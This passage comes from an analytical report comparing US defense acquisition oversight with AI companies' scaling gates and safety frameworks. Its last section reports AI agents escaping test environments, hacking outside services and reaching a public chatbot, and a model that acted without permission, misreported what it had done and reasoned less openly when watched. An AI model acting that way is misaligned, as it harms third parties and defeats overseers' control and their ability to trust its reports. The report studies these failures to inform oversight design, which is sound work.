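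McNicol overstates the 2018 results by calling them "extraordinarily strong in statistical terms". In a simple comparison of the 1960s with the 1970s, a difference this large would occur by chance about 7 or 10 percent of the time, depending on the test. The result is much stronger in a model that allows for funding and program length. But when McNicol removed the extreme programs and those with total package contracts from a simpler version of the model, the effect of Packard's reforms was no longer statistically significant. Four earlier studies disagreed about whether the reforms reduced cost growth.

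Fewer enormous overruns would still be valuable, since a single one can take money from many other programs. The evidence makes it plausible that Packard's reforms as a whole prevented some of these overruns, but it can't show how much the reviews contributed.

#### The looser 1990s

During the 1990s the Secretary's office cut its acquisition staff and relaxed its oversight. In the 2016 paper, average growth in procurement cost rose to 78 percent for programs that began in this period, and seven of the 27 had extreme overruns. This looks like the reverse of the Packard reforms, with cost growth rising as controls loosened. Tests of the rise in the average gave mixed results, but the increase in extreme overruns was statistically significant.

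The increase disappears in the 2018 report, largely because it leaves out unfinished programs. Four programs from the late 1990s with very high cost growth were still under way at the end of fiscal year 2016. Leaving them out avoids relying on forecasts, but it also makes cost growth in the 1990s look lower, because troubled programs often take longer to finish. McNicol suggests that these overruns may have come from unsuccessful experiments with contracts, not from weaker oversight in general. Cost growth in the 1990s is a reason to worry about loosening reviews, but it doesn't settle whether loosening them raised costs.

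### Why costs still grow

Costs still grew under Packard's system, but by less. McNicol thinks the main cause is competition for money before Milestone B. When budgets are tight, a service can fit more programs into its plan by assuming that each will be cheap. The Navy might budget $2 million for each missile, even though its engineers privately expect $2.6 million, because budgeting the higher figure would mean giving up another program.

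The later history of these programs fits this account. Programs that began under Packard's system or the Defense Acquisition Board when money was scarce averaged 15 percent cost growth if they finished before budgets recovered and 45 percent if they continued afterward. Some had probably waited for better budgets to pay for what they had promised from the start. Others used the money to add capabilities, as the Global Broadcast Service, a military satellite communications program, did when it switched to internet technology after 2002.

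McNicol estimated how much each cause contributed for 45 programs that began between 1987 and 2002, whose unit costs grew by an average of 37 percent:

- About 12 percentage points came from decisions to buy more capability.
- About 21 came from unrealistic baselines.
- At most 4 came from poor management or outside events.

The last two figures are rough. McNicol used the errors in programs that began when money was plentiful as a measure of bad management and bad luck, and attributed the rest to unrealistic baselines. This assumes that baselines set when money was plentiful are nearly realistic. If they aren't, unrealistic baselines account for more of the growth.

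Much of this cost growth occurred because the original estimates understated the real price, so the main damage comes when officials must slow or cut other programs to cover the shortfall. McNicol cites a published estimate of this damage, 2 to 8 percent of the original cost, but thinks the upper end could be higher.

A stricter Milestone B review could reject the low estimate, but it would not give the Navy enough money for everything it wants. McNicol sees the underlying problem as a mismatch between what the country asks its forces to do and what it pays for. While that mismatch lasts, the services have a strong reason to submit optimistic estimates for review.

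### Whether central oversight is necessary

Someone could use these studies to argue for weakening the Secretary's reviews. Decades of changes after 1969 had no clear effect on cancellations and did not significantly reduce cost growth any further. McNicol and colleagues found that McNamara's rudimentary process did about as well as its successors, except at preventing extreme overruns. If so, the department might save a lot of time by letting each service review its own programs.

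That exception matters because preventing extreme overruns may be the most useful thing a central review does. The studies also don't test what would happen without central oversight, since the Secretary's office kept some form of it throughout. McNicol argues that later reforms had little effect because they left Packard's basic system in place. If that is right, the record supports simplifying the reviews more than abolishing them.

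Both sides of this argument have a stake in it. The institute did this work under contract for a Pentagon office that analyses the causes of overruns, and that office was part of the central acquisition staff whose value was in question. The outside reviewers of the 2018 report were Paul Kaminski and Frank Kendall, both former Pentagon acquisition chiefs, and Jamie Morin, a former head of the Pentagon's cost analysis office. The military services and their contractors would have more freedom if central reviews were weaker. These interests don't make the numbers wrong, and the institute published its data along with results that weaken its case.

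The 2025 overhaul may eventually provide a better test because it moves authority further from the Secretary's office, but overruns take years to appear. In their 2016 paper, McNicol and colleagues excluded programs that had spent less than about five years in full development. By that standard, nobody can judge the overhaul's effect on costs until the early 2030s.

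## Programs exempted from the gates

McNicol and his colleagues studied only programs that had passed Milestone B, but the Pentagon also develops weapons through routes that avoid it. An exempt program is not subject to the requirement, so no official has to sign a waiver or explain a missed standard.

If the Navy developed its missile through a route called the middle tier, for example, the missile would not legally be a major program, however much it cost. It would need no Milestone B approval, and no price increase could cause a Nunn-McCurdy breach.

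### The Missile Defense Agency

The Missile Defense Agency develops systems to protect the United States and its allies from ballistic missiles. In 2002 the Defense Department allowed it to depart from the usual processes for setting requirements and acquiring weapons, according to GAO. The exemption came from a directive by Secretary Donald Rumsfeld. POGO's *Big Dreams Still Need Oversight* objected that the exemption freed the agency from long-standing rules on cost and testing. POGO thought the department now preferred even a limited missile defense to none.

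An agency that doesn't take its weapons through Milestone B has no Nunn-McCurdy baseline to breach. In 2011 GAO confirmed that the agency's programs did not report such breaches.

The agency planned its work in two-year blocks that would each add new capabilities. According to GAO, the agency began the second block in January 2006 to protect against attacks from North Korea and the Middle East.

#### Early fielding and testing

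In 2004, only two years after the exemption, the agency activated the Ground-Based Midcourse Defense system, its main defense of the American homeland. The system launches interceptors from silos in Alaska and California to hit enemy warheads as they coast through space. It has 44 interceptors, and the Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome needs a price tag and a clear objective to succeed* warns that even a moderate attack would overwhelm them.

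The system has hit its target in just over half of its intercept tests. Commanders can make up for misses by firing several interceptors at each warhead, but at four per warhead, the whole stock would be enough for only 11 warheads. Fielding the system early gave the country some protection against a small attack, though much less than a reliable interceptor would have.

The agency later tried to develop the Redesigned Kill Vehicle, a better version of the part that strikes the warhead. Specialists inside and outside the program repeatedly warned about its technical problems. Defense Daily's *GAO Finds MDA Had Numerous Warnings About RKV Issues, Costs Tripled* reports that costs more than tripled before the program was cancelled. A major program subject to the Nunn-McCurdy rules would have had a critical breach long before its unit cost tripled.

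The agency's next attempt is a completely new interceptor. GAO warned in June 2024 that the plan overlapped design with production and had an optimistic schedule, according to Defense Daily's *GAO Says NGI Plan With Overlapping Design And Production Adds Risk*.

#### The baselines Congress required

In 2010 GAO recommended that the agency report its baselines, and any departures from them, more thoroughly and consistently. The agency's progress report to Congress for 2010 was more comprehensive than the one for 2009, but GAO found unexplained inconsistencies in the cost figures. Six baselines also lacked enough evidence to count as high-quality estimates, so GAO could not tell whether the agency was controlling its costs.

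Congress has since required the agency's director, under the U.S. Code section *Acquisition accountability on the missile defense system*, to set and maintain a baseline for each main element of the system and each designated major subprogram. Congress can measure the programs against these baselines, but the director who sets them also runs the programs.

Test spending has also been hard to track. GAO's *Missile Defense* found that the Missile Defense Agency had accounted for only about $1.3 billion of the at least $3.5 billion it requested for flight tests between March 2017 and September 2020. The requirement to report these costs ended in December 2021.

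In 2020 the Defense Department restored some outside control over the Missile Defense Agency, including more oversight by senior leaders and independent reviews of cost and technical risk. The department invested more than $174 billion in missile defense between the agency's creation and late 2021, according to Shephard Media's *Missile defence acquisition process needs more tweaking, says GAO*. The agency now receives about $10 billion a year.

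### The middle tier of acquisition

Congress created the middle tier in 2015 for weapons that the department could prototype or field within two to five years. Rapid prototyping programs build and test a working model, while rapid fielding programs buy systems that are closer to ready. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions Annual Assessment* (2020) explains that these programs are generally exempt from the traditional acquisition and requirements processes. The statute that defines major programs also excludes middle-tier programs.

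An official starts a middle-tier program by signing an acquisition decision memorandum. The service then sends the Secretary's office updated information on the program's cost, schedule and technology with each budget. In December 2019 the department began requiring certain planning documents, which help officials judge whether a program can deliver within five years. Most of the 13 programs GAO reviewed in 2020 had started without some or all of these documents but had since made significant progress in getting them approved.

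Those 13 programs had a planned cost of $19.5 billion. In its 2026 assessment, GAO counted 23 costly middle-tier programs, worth at least $49 billion. That is about 2 percent of the $2.4 trillion the department plans to spend on its costliest weapons, but the total leaves out much of the later work these programs are likely to need. Space Force programs account for nearly half of the money.

#### Starting with immature technology

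Engineers rate a technology's readiness on a scale from 1 to 9. GAO considers most technologies mature at level 7, when a prototype has worked in realistic conditions, but accepts level 6 for satellites because testing in space is difficult. Of 40 middle-tier programs that began between 2018 and 2025, 18 started with immature technologies, some at level 3 or 4. Eleven programs since 2018 started without identifying which technologies were critical.

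Results varied widely:

| Middle-tier program | Result |
|---|---|
| F-15EX fighter | Started with mature technologies and reached full-rate production within five years |
| New engines for the B-52 bomber | Moved to the conventional process and now expects a first capability 14 years after it started |
| XM30 infantry fighting vehicle | Identified its critical technologies seven years after the Army chose the middle tier, and several were immature |
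| Navy hypersonic anti-ship missile | Ended early without delivering a capability |
| Augmented-reality headsets for Army soldiers | Produced nearly 10,000 headsets that will go into storage, with some possibly used for tests |

The department's policy helps explain the immature technology. Under that policy, the middle tier is not for programs focused mainly on developing technology, but programs may use it to mature a capability before moving to another route. GAO recommended that programs start with mature technologies or develop immature ones separately, and the department agreed.

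#### Outlasting the five-year limit

The limit applies to each prototyping or fielding effort, so a weapon can stay in development much longer. In 2020, most of the 13 programs planned more than one effort. The Army, for example, planned two rounds of prototyping for a long-range cannon, followed by fielding.

The Army's headset program, the Integrated Visual Augmentation System, shows how long an exemption can last. Since 2018 the Army has gone through three acquisition efforts without delivering an operational capability, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026). It now plans to start over with another rapid prototyping program. The five-year clock can also start late. The Army chose the middle tier for the XM30 in 2018, but the department started the clock in 2021, when the program first committed money.

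A program that moves from the middle tier to the conventional process also gets its original Nunn-McCurdy baseline late. Suppose the Navy's missile spends five years in the middle tier, and its estimated price rises from $2 million to $3 million. If the baseline starts at $3 million, the 50 percent increase will never count toward a breach. A national laboratory could exploit a similar gap if each training run had a size limit but nobody added up successive runs on the same model.

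### Software, urgent needs and classified programs

The milestones suit software poorly because programmers can release an update every month and copy it at almost no cost, whereas a factory can mass-produce missiles only after engineers have settled the design. The department's software pathway, set out in an October 2020 instruction, therefore lets programs develop software in small steps. The law excludes programs on this pathway from the definition of a major program.

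The pathway replaces long lists of fixed requirements with shorter documents and agreements with the software's users. Programs that use it must still test their cybersecurity, like programs on other pathways. In March 2025 the Secretary of Defense made this the preferred pathway for weapon system software.

The failure of a conventional program helps the case for this approach. The Space Force spent more than 13 years and $7 billion on OCX, a ground control system for GPS satellites, before ending it in April 2026. GAO found in 2019 that the program was not incorporating users' feedback, which left a growing list of unresolved problems. Testing early versions with users might have exposed these problems sooner, but a different pathway would not have guaranteed that anyone fixed them.

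Spending on the software pathway is hard to trace because GAO left the pathway out of its 2026 weapons assessment. Two middle-tier programs, one for military GPS equipment and one for a ground system, moved to that pathway, so GAO no longer counted them.

The department also has a pathway for equipment that commanders urgently need for a current or expected conflict. It aims to deliver within about two years, so it cuts the documents and testing normally required first. A unit under attack by drones might reasonably accept a jammer that fails one time in five. The department's 2025 acquisition strategy proposes going further, with a route that combines urgent procedures and the middle tier. Programs on this route would use commercial products to deliver linked sensors and weapons within 24 months of a request.

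Highly sensitive classified programs also fall outside the legal definition of a major program, so the usual milestone and cost-breach laws don't apply to them. A small board of senior officials has reviewed a few of them instead, and Congress has ordered similar cost-breach procedures for the largest. GAO leaves classified programs out of its $2.4 trillion total, but notes that they make up a substantial part of the military departments' spending. Secrecy may be necessary, but it prevents outsiders from judging whether the substitute reviews work.

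### The Golden Dome missile shield

Golden Dome, which President Trump ordered in January 2025, is a plan to defend the United States against missiles and drones by linking existing sensors and weapons with new interceptors in space. Its manager, General Michael Guetlein of the Space Force, reports directly to the Deputy Secretary of Defense, bypassing the usual chain of command (Sherman, 2025, *Guetlein given direct line to deputy secretary*). Guetlein has said that the Secretary delegated to him a "whole list of authorities" (Arms Control Association, *Golden Dome Czar Studying Architecture Options*).

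#### Which rules apply

The Pentagon does not appear to have said publicly whether Golden Dome as a whole is a major defense acquisition program. Its projected cost of $185 billion is far above the legal thresholds, so it would normally count as one unless the department treats it as a collection of separate programs or places it in an excluded category.

The rules for some of the likely parts are clearer:

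- Parts that the Missile Defense Agency develops as elements of the missile defense system need the baselines that Congress requires of that agency.
- The Space Force's newest missile-tracking satellites, which a shield of this kind would need, are middle-tier programs.
- The space-based interceptors are still prototypes. Twelve companies are developing them under 20 agreements worth up to $3.2 billion, according to MeriTalk's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years*.

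The prototype agreements use "other transaction" authority, which lets the department avoid many ordinary contracting rules. That authority doesn't by itself determine which milestone rules will apply if the interceptors go into production.

Cost-breach rules that apply only to individual programs can miss growth in the total cost of the shield. If the department kept adding satellites through new programs that each stayed on budget, the total could double without a breach. GAO found a similar gap in its 2026 review of the missile-tracking satellites. It recommended that the Space Development Agency, which buys them, develop a schedule for the entire network and a reliable cost estimate.

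#### What Congress gets instead

Congress has written reporting rules specifically for Golden Dome. The fiscal year 2026 defense authorization act requires a report on the shield's design, budgets and test schedules, according to Federal Budget IQ's *The FY26 National Defense Authorization Act*. The act also withholds travel and other funds until the administration reports on scope, cost and timeline, according to Progressive Policy Institute's *The Good the Bad and the Ugly in the NDAA* (2025). Payload reports that Congress will get quarterly briefings until the shield is fully operational.

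The 2026 defense spending bill calls for a Golden Dome spending plan within 60 days, with measures of cost, schedule and performance. From fiscal year 2028, the department must also submit a separate budget volume for the program. Lawmakers added these requirements after complaining that they had too little information to oversee the roughly $23 billion Congress had already provided, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants More Insight into Golden Dome Budget*.

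These reports could help Congress decide whether to keep funding the program, but they are a weaker check than a Nunn-McCurdy certification. As these accounts describe them, none requires the Secretary to end or justify the program if its cost exceeds a set limit.

In August 2026 Guetlein said that the department had committed 90 percent of $22.5 billion in less than six months, according to Federal News Network's *Golden Dome cost estimate draws Pentagon pushback* (2026). The money came from a reconciliation bill, which gave him more freedom in spending it than ordinary appropriations would.

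Nobody outside the program can easily judge whether its cost is under control. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated that the shield could cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years, but it priced a system based on the President's order because it did not know what the Pentagon was building. The CBO's head of national security analysis said that Guetlein's office had refused to meet his staff. Guetlein called the CBO's figure a "myth". The Pentagon's estimate of $185 billion covers deployment over about ten years, so the gap between the two estimates does not measure an overrun. A public baseline would let Congress track later cost growth even if the CBO and Guetlein's office never agreed.

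Guetlein has offered his own test for the space-based interceptors: "If we cannot do it affordably, we will not go into production." The test is sensible, but if his office also decides what counts as affordable, it will be judging its own program.

### The case for exempting programs

The strongest evidence for faster routes is how slow the normal one is. In GAO's 2026 assessment, the 43 major programs that had delivered a first capability took an average of 11 years to do so. Seventeen others expected to take more than 12. A weapon that arrives that late may face threats its designers did not foresee, and troops have to use older equipment until it arrives.

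Leading companies that develop complex products review the case for each product at least every six months, according to GAO's June 2026 report. They start with a "minimum viable product", a version with just enough capability for customers to find it useful, and save their largest investments until they have validated its design. If one technology isn't ready, they leave it for a later version. The Navy could do the same by fielding a simple missile first and adding the ambitious seeker once it works.

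This is a good argument for making many small decisions based on real test results, but most middle-tier programs don't work that way. The 23 programs in GAO's assessment cost more than $2 billion each on average, and 14 of them did not intend to develop a minimum viable product. Four of the 23 had fully adopted the practice, compared with one of 19 major programs (Bennet 2026, *GAO Report*). The middle tier's slightly higher rate doesn't mean much with so few programs.

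Programs more often seek early user feedback than formally commit to it. Of the 48 programs that GAO assessed on these practices, 45 said they used or planned to use feedback from the troops, but only 13 had, or planned to have, formal agreements to keep users involved during development.

### Whether exempt programs do better

GAO sees growing evidence that the middle tier is not delivering usable weapons faster. In its view, the services have largely used the middle tier to develop immature technology. GAO's example of success is the F-15EX, a new version of a fighter that the Air Force had flown for decades. The F-15EX shows that a mature design can move quickly through the middle tier, but the Air Force might also have bought the plane quickly through a well-tailored conventional program.

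Conventional programs have serious failures too. The gates did not prevent the Navy from starting construction of its Constellation-class frigates too soon. It committed more than $3.4 billion to build six of the ships before it had finished the basic design. In November 2025 it stopped work on four of them, and the other two remain under review.

Comparing how often programs start with immature technology is also misleading. In GAO's 2006 study, 13 of 18 conventional programs had at least one immature technology when they entered full development. The middle-tier figure is lower, at 18 of 40, but the two figures come from different samples and methods, two decades apart. Prototyping is supposed to help technologies mature, so an immature seeker is less worrying in a prototype than in a missile about to enter full development. The immature seeker becomes a problem when the program promises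 to field the missile within five years.

GAO's selection of programs may make the middle tier look worse than it is. GAO mainly examined programs expensive enough to have counted as major on the conventional route. Smaller, simpler projects may suit the middle tier better, but the assessment includes few of them. However, the cost figures leave out much of the follow-on work, which makes the middle tier look better.

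GAO has stronger evidence about what programs should know before they proceed. In 2020 it compared cost and schedule growth in 21 major programs that had or had not completed certain engineering steps on time:

| Step | Unit cost growth, with and without the step | Schedule growth, with and without the step |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary design review before full development | −13% and 34% | 12% and 46% |
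| At least 90% of design drawings released by the critical design review | −6% and 45% | 10% and 50% |
| Complete prototype tested by the critical design review | Not listed | 13% and 43% |

GAO found these differences statistically significant, but they may overstate the benefit of each step, because easier programs are more likely to finish their drawings and prototypes on time. All 21 programs followed the conventional route, so the comparison can't show whether exemption itself helps or hurts.

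A fair test would match exempt and conventional programs by size, difficulty and technological maturity at the start. It would follow each weapon until troops could use it or the department gave up on it, and count the cost of every follow-on effort. Until somebody does this, the evidence supports a faster route for designs that already work, but gives little reason to exempt expensive programs whose main technologies are still unproven.

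## How an AI scaling gate compares with an acquisition gate

The national laboratory in the earlier examples is hypothetical, but AI companies already set limits on their own training, and in 2026 two of them stopped or delayed some of it. A company that decides whether its own model is safe has much the same conflict of interest as a military service that approves its own missile. The companies' experience therefore helps show which parts of the acquisition system apply to AI, although a company answers to investors and customers, while a state project would answer to political leaders.

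### The companies' written rules

Several companies have published policies that set conditions for halting AI development and deployment if their safeguards can't manage the risks, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The policies typically call for tests during training and before and after deployment.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds. A model with "High" capability could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and it needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it. A model with "Critical" capability could create new ways of causing it, and also needs safeguards during development. In cybersecurity, for example, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

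An internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards are adequate, but OpenAI's management makes the final decision, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. The framework also contains something like a waiver. If another company releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements, provided the overall level of risk doesn't rise. A single competitor's release could therefore be enough to trigger the adjustment, whereas the old Milestone B waiver depended on a threat to critical national security objectives.

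Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, once had a firmer rule, a commitment to pause training powerful models if their capabilities outran its safeguards (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). It dropped that pledge in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. Congress had made a similar change to Milestone B in December 2024, when it replaced conditions that an official had to certify with factors to consider.

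By November 2026 OpenAI had a process that looked more like the Pentagon's milestones. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research in isolated computing environments, use by its employees, and public release. A model needs a safety review to advance from one stage to the next. The U.S. Code gives each milestone decision to one identifiable official, but the OpenAI post is vague about who decides. It says the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

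### What the companies stopped in 2026

| Work stopped | How long | Who decided | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on OpenAI's latest models intended for deployment | Two weeks | OpenAI | The Hugging Face incident in July, along with concern about a new model's hacking ability |
| OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | OpenAI | The same |
| Training, evaluation and tool use for OpenAI's most capable models | 11 days in September | OpenAI | An agent that got around the company's internet restrictions |
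| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October, then dropped | OpenAI | Poor results in internal tests |
| Initial training of Anthropic's next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Anthropic | No specific incident |

**The August pause.** Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that in July, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked five services, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately halted research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then paused some reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for doing tasks successfully.

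A written threshold also contributed to the slowdown. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that a new model called Astra, which had not been involved in the hack, might have Critical hacking ability. Axios reported that the framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the hack and the Astra finding as reasons for slowing down, but OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) ties the two-week pause to the hack. The threshold seems to have had more effect on what stayed on hold after the pause.

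The incident also exposed a gap in coverage. OpenAI later tested the safeguards from its public products and concluded that they would have prevented the hack. Before July, it had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier reinforcement learning runs, and had not monitored every run in which a model used tools. The new monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitors, which is one reason a company might be tempted to leave some runs out.

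On 20 September an OpenAI research model in training, which was supposed to be offline, exploited a fault in the network's address system and reached a public chatbot. A monitor raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the run stopped about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Under the procedure OpenAI had described in August, staff were expected to pause a run if they couldn't show within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert was false. If this alert had the highest priority, staff took much longer than the procedure allowed.

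OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, as IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports. It also built a "control room" that can halt a research workload's output within 35 seconds of an order.

OpenAI dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed that the model sometimes continued tasks without asking permission or misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". That bar does not appear to have been one of the framework's capability thresholds, since those cover biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. The decision applied to one release, and OpenAI hopes to train later models from the same base, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

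OpenAI published guidelines on 29 September for making reinforcement learning safer. In them, OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The guidelines did not stop any training, and they don't cover internal or external deployment. By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases as one of its new processes.

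Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company would postpone the first stage of training for its latest model to improve security and alignment. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes him as wanting "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". The delay will continue if Anthropic isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

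OpenAI halted valuable work within weeks of discovering a problem, and did so again in September. In this respect the record is more encouraging than that of the Pentagon, which kept buying F-35s through years of failed tests and missed deadlines. But the two broad pauses followed incidents, so the companies' rules worked more like the Nunn-McCurdy Act than like a milestone review. Each company made every decision about its own work, and in most cases it could decide when to start again.

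Outsiders can't easily check the pauses either. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date for its training run or will see the new one. It adds that Anthropic's share prospectus of 26 October, five weeks before Amodei's announcement, had already disclosed a delay of more than a month. The author still believes that Anthropic moved the date, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

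### Companies or the law

Both companies proposed broader gates on 30 November. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues that developers should have to show they have sufficient safeguards before their models pass each of a series of capability thresholds. It says the September pause came "at a real competitive cost" and that OpenAI didn't know whether other laboratories were following comparable standards. Amodei wants government agencies, or organizations they license, to test models and be able to block training or deployment.

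Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* explains that the main difference is who decides. OpenAI would rely on an agreement among laboratories but does not say who would verify it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Amodei would rely on legislation, and would also make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successor.

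Amodei's plan is closer to reactor licensing than to weapons acquisition, because the government would judge models that private companies want to build. A law written for those companies might not cover a state AGI project, so a government could regulate its AI industry strictly while holding its own laboratory to weak rules.

### Matching the parts

| Part of the acquisition system | Counterpart for the national laboratory | Nearest company example |
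|---|---|---|
| Milestone | Approval before a larger training run or wider use | OpenAI's safety review before each new stage |
| Milestone decision authority | An official outside the laboratory who accepts or rejects the safety case | OpenAI's management, advised by its Safety Advisory Group |
| Baseline | The safety results and limits in the first accepted safety case | The original target dates for Anthropic's safety goals |
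| Nunn-McCurdy breach | A test result or incident outside those limits | The agent that reached the internet in September |
| Waiver | A signed decision to train although a requirement is unmet | OpenAI's option to adjust requirements after a rival's release |
| Concurrency | Training or internal use before safety tests are finished | Anthropic's use of new models before an audit is complete |
| Exemption | Models or uses that the rule does not cover | Internal uses outside OpenAI's governance framework |

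Acquisition milestones, waivers and exemptions have close counterparts in AI scaling gates, because they concern who may give permission and what needs it. For example, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to models the company has released externally, but only in some cases to models it uses internally. Under such a rule, a laboratory could use a powerful model internally without the review that a public release would need.

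Concurrency, in which the Pentagon buys aircraft before testing ends, also has a close parallel in AI scaling. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of the company's retired safety goals, describes audits that look for signs of misalignment in new models. The official in charge of the scaling policy "can (and usually will)" let staff use a new model temporarily before the audit is complete. Anthropic committed to finishing each audit within a reasonable time and to examining these decisions in its public risk reports. This is more disclosure than the Pentagon must give about its early purchases. But employees may come to depend on the model before the audit ends, which would make a bad result harder to act on.

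Baselines are the loosest match between the two gates. Anthropic archives the old version of each goal beside its replacement, much as a weapons program has an original and a current baseline. In April 2026, the company planned to finish the first phase of a study of extreme security measures by 15 May. It later moved the date to 30 September, saying it had shifted resources to other security work. That delay of four and a half months is much easier to measure than whether a model has become less safe than its predecessor.

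### When the evidence is a matter of dispute

Analysts can disagree about what a missile will cost, but once the department has accepted an estimate, anyone can calculate whether the unit cost has grown by 25 percent. A safety case, by contrast, depends on whether the reader finds its argument convincing.

Astra illustrates the problem. OpenAI gave it the hardest tasks from the evaluation behind the Hugging Face incident, and planted bait to see whether it would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. Astra never went for the bait, whereas an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 56 percent of tests without its usual safeguards.

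80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) says safety testers found that Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told somebody was reading it. By this account, the testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. OpenAI concluded that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". Both positions can be honest, because a company may rely on monitoring and restricted access even if it isn't sure how the model would behave without them.

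Test results are weaker evidence if the model recognises some of the tests. Suppose the national laboratory runs 100 bait tests and its model passes all of them. Statistically, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 percent. If the model recognised 50 of the tests and behaved well only for that reason, the other 50 are the only useful evidence, and the failure rate could be as high as about 6 percent. If the laboratory can't tell how many tests the model recognised, it can't calculate a meaningful upper limit on the failure rate.

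OpenAI hopes to make part of the process more objective by using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next word of a text. A common scale could show how large an advance a new model is, which would help determine when a gate applies. But perplexity measures capability, which doesn't establish whether a model is safe. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Diario TI adds that outsiders can't verify OpenAI's figures because they come from its internal code.

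The methods for judging safety cases are also new. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) calls the debate about safety cases for the most advanced AI systems "nascent". *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) argues that AI risk management could take decades of research to mature, and therefore recommends that companies adopt imperfect commitments early and keep revising them. This approach is practical, but it makes it harder to tell an honest correction from a weakened standard.

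The acquisition record makes AI scaling gates look more reliable than they would be. Pentagon officials have approved programs whose technology was immature by a widely understood readiness scale, and they have ignored independent cost estimates. An official who wants a training run to go ahead would find it easier to defend a generous reading of the evidence, because specialists already dispute it. Some safety facts, such as whether an agent has reached the internet, are as clear as a price, but they usually become available after something has gone wrong.

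### Harm during training and internal use

A missile with a faulty seeker can injure people during a test, but it does the most harm after the Navy puts it on ships. The milestone system can therefore tolerate many mistakes in development. But an AI agent can attack other people's computers while its developer is still testing it, as OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face in July. In the milder September incident, an agent still in training got past its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot.

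A gate before public release would have come too late for either incident. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) accordingly proposed that developers be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy. Internal use needs attention too. When OpenAI deploys a model internally, employees can give it access to the wider internet, company messages and source code, so it may have more opportunities to cause damage than it had during training.

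Even a gate before training has a problem that Milestone B does not, because no one can test a model that doesn't exist yet. The Navy can build a trial seeker and fly it before committing to full development, but the national laboratory's director has to use smaller training runs to predict what the model will be able to do. OpenAI suspected in August that Astra had Critical capability and confirmed it on 1 September, when the model already existed. A rule that depends on measuring a capability may therefore take effect only after the model has it.

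The acquisition record also overstates how well gates would work for AI, because most of its gates would leave the dangerous period uncovered. But a decision to stop may be easier to carry out in AI than the record suggests. By the time the F-35 reached full-rate production, there were more than 990 aircraft to repair or abandon, whereas OpenAI restarted its largest planned run after a hold lasting weeks. A laboratory can usually save a model partway through training and continue later, and it has no production line that constantly needs new orders, so it mainly loses time and the use of its computers.

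### Months instead of years

Weapons programs took about two years to prepare the documents for a milestone, whereas OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra about a month after GPT-6 Astra. If the national laboratory produced a new model every three months and each approval took two years, seven more models would be waiting by the time the official decided on the first.

AI development may also be getting faster. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as quickly as a year earlier, and its researchers attributed much of the change to help from AI. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* contrasts this pace with the slowness of political institutions. He has called a six-week delay "substantial", because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

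AI development moves faster than weapons acquisition, so reviews at an AI scaling gate would be worse than the acquisition record suggests. Testers would have less time to find faults, and evidence about one model could be out of date for the next. A laboratory could also argue that a three-month review would make it lose its entire lead over a rival, which is a stronger argument than any the Navy could make about a missile due in ten years.

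But the acquisition record may understate how willing officials would be to refuse approval at an AI gate. Rejecting a weapon can waste a decade of work, while OpenAI lost one release in a rapid series when it dropped GPT-6.1 Astra. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described that decision as part of the normal course of business. An official who reviews several models a year would also learn quickly which warnings mattered, whereas a Pentagon official may change jobs long before a missile reaches the fleet.

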